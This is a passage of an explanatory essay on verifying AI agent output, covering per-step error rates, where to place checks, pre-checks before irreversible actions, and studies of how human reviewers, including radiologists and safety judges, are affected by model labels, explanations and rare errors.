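Real errors don't follow such a simple pattern. An agent that repairs half its errors is effectively 99.5% reliable per step and completes 78% of such tasks. Errors also cluster. If half of the tasks have no errors and the other half have a 2% error rate per step, average reliability per step is still 99%, but 68% of tasks succeed. METR's time horizons suggest such clustering. A constant error rate would put the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, but for GPT-5 it was less than a fifth. When errors cluster,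 it is worth checking tasks that show signs of trouble more closely than the rest.

The next table again assumes independent errors and adds checks that catch 80% of failures and never reject correct work. When a check finds a fault, the agent redoes the work done since the previous check.

| Plan | Average steps worked | Tasks that end right |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 50 | 60% |
| One check at the end | 73 | 88% |
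| A check every 10 steps | 54 | 90% |

Checking partway saves a lot of repeated work here but adds little accuracy. It could even reduce accuracy, because half-finished work is often hard to test. If the partway checks caught only 60% of failures, 81% of the tasks would be completed correctly. Checks are therefore best placed where something can be tested, such as a function that runs or a table whose totals should agree. The calculation also assumes that a second attempt is independent of the first, but an agent that has misread its instructions will usually repeat the mistake.

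Checking can lower the success rate when an agent has only one attempt. Iyengar examined agents that fix real software faults in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. With one attempt per fault, 32.5% of the fixes worked. Submitting only those that a language-model verifier rated above 0.5 cut the figure to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some working fixes and the agent had no others to submit. A lenient threshold worked best with two attempts, and a stricter one with four or more. More attempts would not have fixed every fault, since for 26 of the 500, none of the 175 submitted systems had produced a working fix.

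Kiyani and colleagues tested step-by-step checking on Sudoku, where one wrong digit often makes the rest of the puzzle unsolvable. The system scored each proposed digit with a quick check and ran a reliable check when the score was neither high nor low. It also ran the reliable check on a few randomly chosen digits with high or low scores and used the results to adjust its thresholds. The target in the table is the share of wrong digits that the system may accept, and of right digits that it may reject, without a reliable check.

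| Policy | Puzzles solved | Reliable checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable check on every digit | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Selective, 1% target | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Selective, 5% target | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Selective, 10% target | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Low-cost score only | 33.6% | 0 |

Selective checking kept most of the benefit with about half of the checks. The saving was smaller on the study's hardest mathematics problems, where the lightweight score was less decisive. The selective system solved 60% of these problems with 2 reliable checks each, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 checks. The method in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) also directed checks to the uncertain steps of a solution. It used 44% fewer verifier calls on competition mathematics and was more accurate than voting or picking the best of several finished answers.

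Steps that the agent can't undo, such as sending a payment or deleting records, need a check beforehand even when the model is confident. If the payment is step 31 of the 50-step task, there is a 26% chance that something has gone wrong before it. Checking the work just before the payment, and redoing it if the check finds a failure, lowers this to about 7% if the check catches 80% of failures. The same check after the payment would find as many errors, but too late to prevent the loss. A better design postpones the irreversible step. The agent can prepare the payment, draft the email or make its changes on a copy, so that one thorough check covers all the work before anything takes effect.

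The agent could also pause and ask the user, but the model shouldn't decide when to do so. The models in *Why Don't You Know?* hardly ever asked what an ambiguous question meant, and an agent that guesses the meaning of "delete the old files" may report high confidence at every step. The program that runs the agent should therefore force a pause before actions on a preset list. It should show the user the exact files or amount, because a general question about whether to continue wouldn't reveal the misunderstanding.

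## Human reviewers and where their attention goes

A person who has just approved 999 answers may read the next one less carefully, whereas a unit test runs the same way every time. People also read an answer differently once they have seen a risk label, a confidence figure or the model's reasons. The formula for the value of a check includes *r*, the chance that the check repairs an error. An error signal used to choose which answers a person reviews can also change *r*.

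### A risk score that sets the number of readers

The best evidence on scaling human checks to risk comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, an image-recognition system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

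The table also uses the trial's detection figures, as given by Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis.

| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

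Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found, so for the AI group it is 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55). The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (*p* = 0.031). The rate of cancers between screenings was 12% lower with AI support, but this difference was not significant (95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher). The trial still met its main aim of showing that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI support, because the whole interval was below that limit.

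Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%, close to what the rule alone would produce. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of the examinations went to a single reader, an average of 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2. But *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that even halving the number of readings would have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload in Norway, because a reading takes 30 to 60 seconds and radiologists have many other duties.

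The rule for assigning readers removed a reader from nine examinations in ten and never added one, since the highest-risk examinations had two readers in both groups. The higher sensitivity must therefore have come from a change in how radiologists read. The system showed them the risk score and marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 to 10. The marks may have shown them where to look, a high score may have made them look more carefully, or a lighter workload may have left them more alert. To separate these effects, a trial would need a third group in which the score sets the number of readers but nobody sees the score or the marks.

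It is also unclear whether finding all of the extra cancers was a benefit. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet detection at screening rose by 1.4 per 1,000 women while cancers diagnosed between screenings fell by only 0.2. So most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced before the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Sánchez's review points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths. But sensitivity also rose for invasive cancers, which are more dangerous.

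The trial shows that people can spend much less effort checking low-risk cases without an obvious rise in missed cases. But it had a signal developed for one narrow task and a reliable way to count misses afterwards, and few teams that review text have either.

### When reviewers see the model's answer

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The questions included whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, whether a model was being deceptive and whether statements about a culture were true. Three people judged each question without help, three more judged it with one kind of assistance, and another three with a second kind. The most common of each group's three answers counted as the human answer.

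In the first kind of assistance, Claude Sonnet gave up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason but no confidence figure. In the second, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. The table shows how human accuracy changed with assistance, for questions grouped by whether the model's own answer was right.

| Questions | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Smaller questions (Gemini) |
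|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Model wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Model right | 7.3 points higher | 11.5 points higher |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people did better on the questions the model got right and worse on those it got wrong. For a reviewer, the losses matter more, since the system already has the model's right answers. Unassisted people would have corrected Sonnet on 127 of every 1,000 questions, but people shown its candidates would have corrected it on about 71.

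The same happened in a task close to real safety monitoring. Unassisted people correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% for people shown candidates and 84.9% for people given smaller questions. Both assisted groups were more accurate than unassisted people on safe plans.

Offering alternatives did not make people much better at spotting a wrong answer. When Sonnet's top-ranked candidate was wrong but another was right, people who picked a listed candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception and 16% on questions about which reply a user preferred. They couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, so they weren't deferring to it. Perhaps the features that led Sonnet to rank the wrong answer first also made that answer attractive to people.

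The comparison has two weaknesses. Shi and colleagues collected each condition in a separate study and have no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also judged the model right or wrong by its standalone answer, which could differ from the advice people saw. On two of the eight question sets, the standalone models could search the web but the assistants could not. Candidates lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on one of these sets, so bad advice may explain part of the overall loss, in addition to misplaced trust.

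Choosing between the human's and the model's answers afterwards did not recover the lost corrections. A perfect selector would have reached 78.0% accuracy with unassisted people and Sonnet, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of question set, confidence signal, calibration method and human–model pairing. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, picked on the test questions, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than from always using the more accurate of the two. The signals were too weak, with AUROCs of 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's and only 0.64 for agreement among the human judges.

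Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that showing people the model's answer made them over-rely on it when the model's confidence was low, which is when their own judgement is most needed. This is a problem for risk-scaled review, which creates that situation by design if it sends the least confident answers to a person with the model's answer already filled in.

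Telling reviewers to try harder may not help. In Shi and colleagues' data, people who took much longer did not consistently become more accurate. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* reports that nurses in experiments failed to recognise wrong AI predictions, and that lack of effort was not the reason. Withholding the model's verdict is more promising. Shi and colleagues report that people in an earlier fact-checking study relied on the model more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its conclusion. They also suggest, but did not test, asking for the reviewer's judgement before showing any advice.

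Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, instead showed people reasons against the assistant's answer when their current trust in the assistant was high, and reasons for it when that trust was low. This cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38% among laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Forced pauses also reduced over-reliance.

### Explanations and confidence figures

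Reviewers often see a confidence figure or an explanation beside the answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested both on students. Each student answered ten hard questions with help from an AI that was right on six of them. One experiment used visual puzzles about finding the missing panel of a pattern, and the other used logic questions from a law-school admission test. Twenty people received each kind of support.

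In the table, agreement is how often people chose the AI's answer when it was right, and recovery is how often they gave the right answer when the AI was wrong.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement, puzzles | Recovery, puzzles | Agreement, logic | Recovery, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

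On the puzzles, people corrected the AI more than twice as often with probabilities as with explanations, making 30 corrections against 13, each out of 80 chances. This is limited evidence that fluent explanations hide errors. Each group had only 20 people, and the difference across all four kinds of support was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.055). The two groups were also judging different AIs, because the probabilities came from an image network trained on such puzzles and the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The first version of the paper was titled "The Persuasion Paradox", according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). The paper was revised in August 2026, and its claims are now more cautious.

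On the logic questions, people who read the explanation did best. They got 72.5% right, compared with 47.0% for those who saw probabilities, and were the only group to beat the AI's own 60%. Their advantage in accuracy was statistically significant. Their advantage in recovery is less certain, because the paper reports exactly the same test statistic for both, and one may be a copying error. Even this group left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

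Cohen and colleagues offer two reasons for the contrast. First, a reader can compare a written argument with the text of a logic question, but has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. Second, ChatGPT-5 often spread its probabilities over several options on the puzzles, but frequently gave a very high probability to a wrong answer on the logic questions. A displayed confidence figure can help a reviewer only if it separates right answers from wrong ones, and a high figure on a wrong answer makes the reviewer more likely to accept it.

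An explanation can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In a smaller experiment with 27 students, accuracy on the puzzles rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. Their average confidence, on a five-point scale, rose only after they saw the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a doubtful reason to skip a second review.

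### Performance on similar past cases

A third option is to show how often the system was right on similar cases. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested this with 272 people who judged whether 40 individuals earned more than $80,000 a year. Their AI, a standard statistical classifier called a random forest, was right on 80% of the cases. They trained a decision tree to group cases by where the classifier tended to fail, then showed participants the classifier's accuracy within the relevant group.

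| Information shown | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction, and told once that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Prediction and its confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, whom Behzad and colleagues had recruited separately. Stating the overall accuracy helped little, since that figure is the same for every case.

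The classifier was wrong on eight of the 40 cases. The figure on the screen was appropriately low for four of these and misleadingly high for the other four. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who saw either figure followed the AI's wrong predictions less when the figure was low and more when it was high.

When the AI was wrong but confident, people who saw the similar-cases figure were slightly less likely to follow the AI than people who saw the confidence figure, but the difference was not significant, and both groups were more likely to follow it than people who saw neither figure. These results don't support a later article's claim that the similar-cases figure is especially valuable in such cases. The article, *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), draws on the same experiment and recommends the figure to doctors.

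Other experiments on past cases had conflicting results. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing people the AI's past performance probably led them to rely on it more even when it was wrong, while showing its confidence helped them distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), showing people examples of similar cases with the model's predictions reduced over-reliance. The results may differ because reviewers can compare examples, but not a success rate, with the present case.

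### Why reviewers miss rare errors

A reviewer who seldom finds an error has good reason to expect none. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, shows how much this expectation can matter. Suppose each answer gives the reviewer an impression *x* of how suspicious it looks. Right answers average 0 and wrong ones average *d*, and impressions of both kinds vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. A reviewer who wants to minimise the expected harm should reject an answer when

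$$x>\frac{d}{2}+\frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{(1-p)\,H}{p\,L}$$

Here *p* is the share of wrong answers the reviewer expects, *H* is the harm from rejecting a right answer and *L* is the loss from missing a wrong one. The smaller *p* is, the more suspicious an answer has to look before the reviewer rejects it. The reviewer's skill, *d*, is 2 throughout the table.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Errors caught | Right answers rejected | Errors caught if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm |
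|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% | 98% |
| 30% | 72% | 8% | 96% |
| 10% | 46% | 2% | 85% |
| 2% | 17% | 0.2% | 58% |

An equally skilled reviewer catches most errors when half of the answers are wrong, but misses most of them when only one in fifty is wrong. Experiments on visual search show the same tendency. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in *Nature* in 2005 that people missed far more targets when targets were rare, and later studies repeated the result with baggage X-rays and mammograms. In the calculation, the reviewer misses errors because rejecting every slightly odd answer would produce far more false alarms than catches, not because of carelessness. The last column suggests that a team can prevent many of these misses by making clear that they are worse than false alarms, provided it accepts the extra false alarms without blaming the reviewer.

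Sánchez's review notes that clinicians' vigilance also declines with tiredness, interruptions and heavy caseloads. Shi and colleagues cite older research on automation, in which people with heavy workloads monitored a system worst when they trusted it most. As a model improves, its reviewers will find fewer errors and trust it more, and both changes tend to make their checking worse.

If a reviewer's queue is made up of risky answers and 30% of them are wrong, the reviewer finds errors often enough to keep looking and reads fewer answers in total. The error signal therefore puts more errors in front of the reviewer and raises the share the reviewer catches.

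Answers outside the queue can get too little attention. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in German breast screening spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations that the AI had tagged as normal, compared with 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified. The unclassified examinations were probably harder to read, so the tag may not have caused the whole difference. The shorter readings also did no obvious harm, since detection in that programme was higher with AI than without it (6.7 against 5.7 per 1,000). But a "low risk" label on a wrong answer is a confident error, and it encourages the reviewer to check less carefully when the signal has failed.

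Showing reviewers the labels suits routine review, as long as the labels are right, but hiding them suits random audits, which are meant to find errors the signal missed. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 hard-looking answers, of which 30% are wrong, and 90 easy-looking ones, of which 2% are wrong. If the labels are accurate, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, the model above predicts that the reviewer will catch about 22 of the 32 errors but only 17% of those in the easy group. If the answers are mixed together without labels, it predicts that the reviewer will catch about 18 errors overall but 58% of those in the easy group.

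A team can also mix known wrong answers into the queue and count how many the reviewer catches. This keeps errors from becoming too rare and measures *r* directly. The planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones, because obvious mistakes would overstate the reviewer's ability, and someone has to remove them before release. The same test shows which reviewers are good at the task. *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (CU Boulder Today, 2026) describes a study of nearly 4,000 people whose ability to match faces varied widely. EU law will require two people to confirm a face match, and the study's lead author, David Dobolyi, argues that organisations should measure the people as well as the system.

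### What researchers have tested on language models

Much of this evidence comes from images or simple classifiers:

| Effect on people | Main evidence | What they were checking |
|---|---|---|
| One reader for low-risk cases, two for high-risk ones | Randomised trial | Mammograms |
| Shorter reading after a "normal" label | Observation in routine screening | Mammograms |
| Fewer corrections when the model assists | Large comparison without random assignment | Questions also answered by language models |
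| Explanations against confidence figures | Small randomised experiments | Logic questions with a language model, and puzzles with mixed systems |
| Accuracy on similar past cases | Randomised comparison of displays | Income predictions by a random forest |
| More misses when targets are rare | Visual-search experiments | Images, including baggage X-rays and mammograms |

AI support helped radiologists find cancers in images, a bounded visual task, but a randomised trial in Sánchez's review shows that this benefit may not carry over to open-ended reasoning. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

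None of these studies tested how a "low risk" label on language model output affects reviewers, which is the effect that matters most for risk-scaled checking. An experiment could give all reviewers the same answers, a few of them wrong, and randomly assign who sees the labels. Each reviewer would need to check many answers, because the effect depends on errors being rare. At a 2% error rate, a reviewer who reads 100 answers would see only about two errors.
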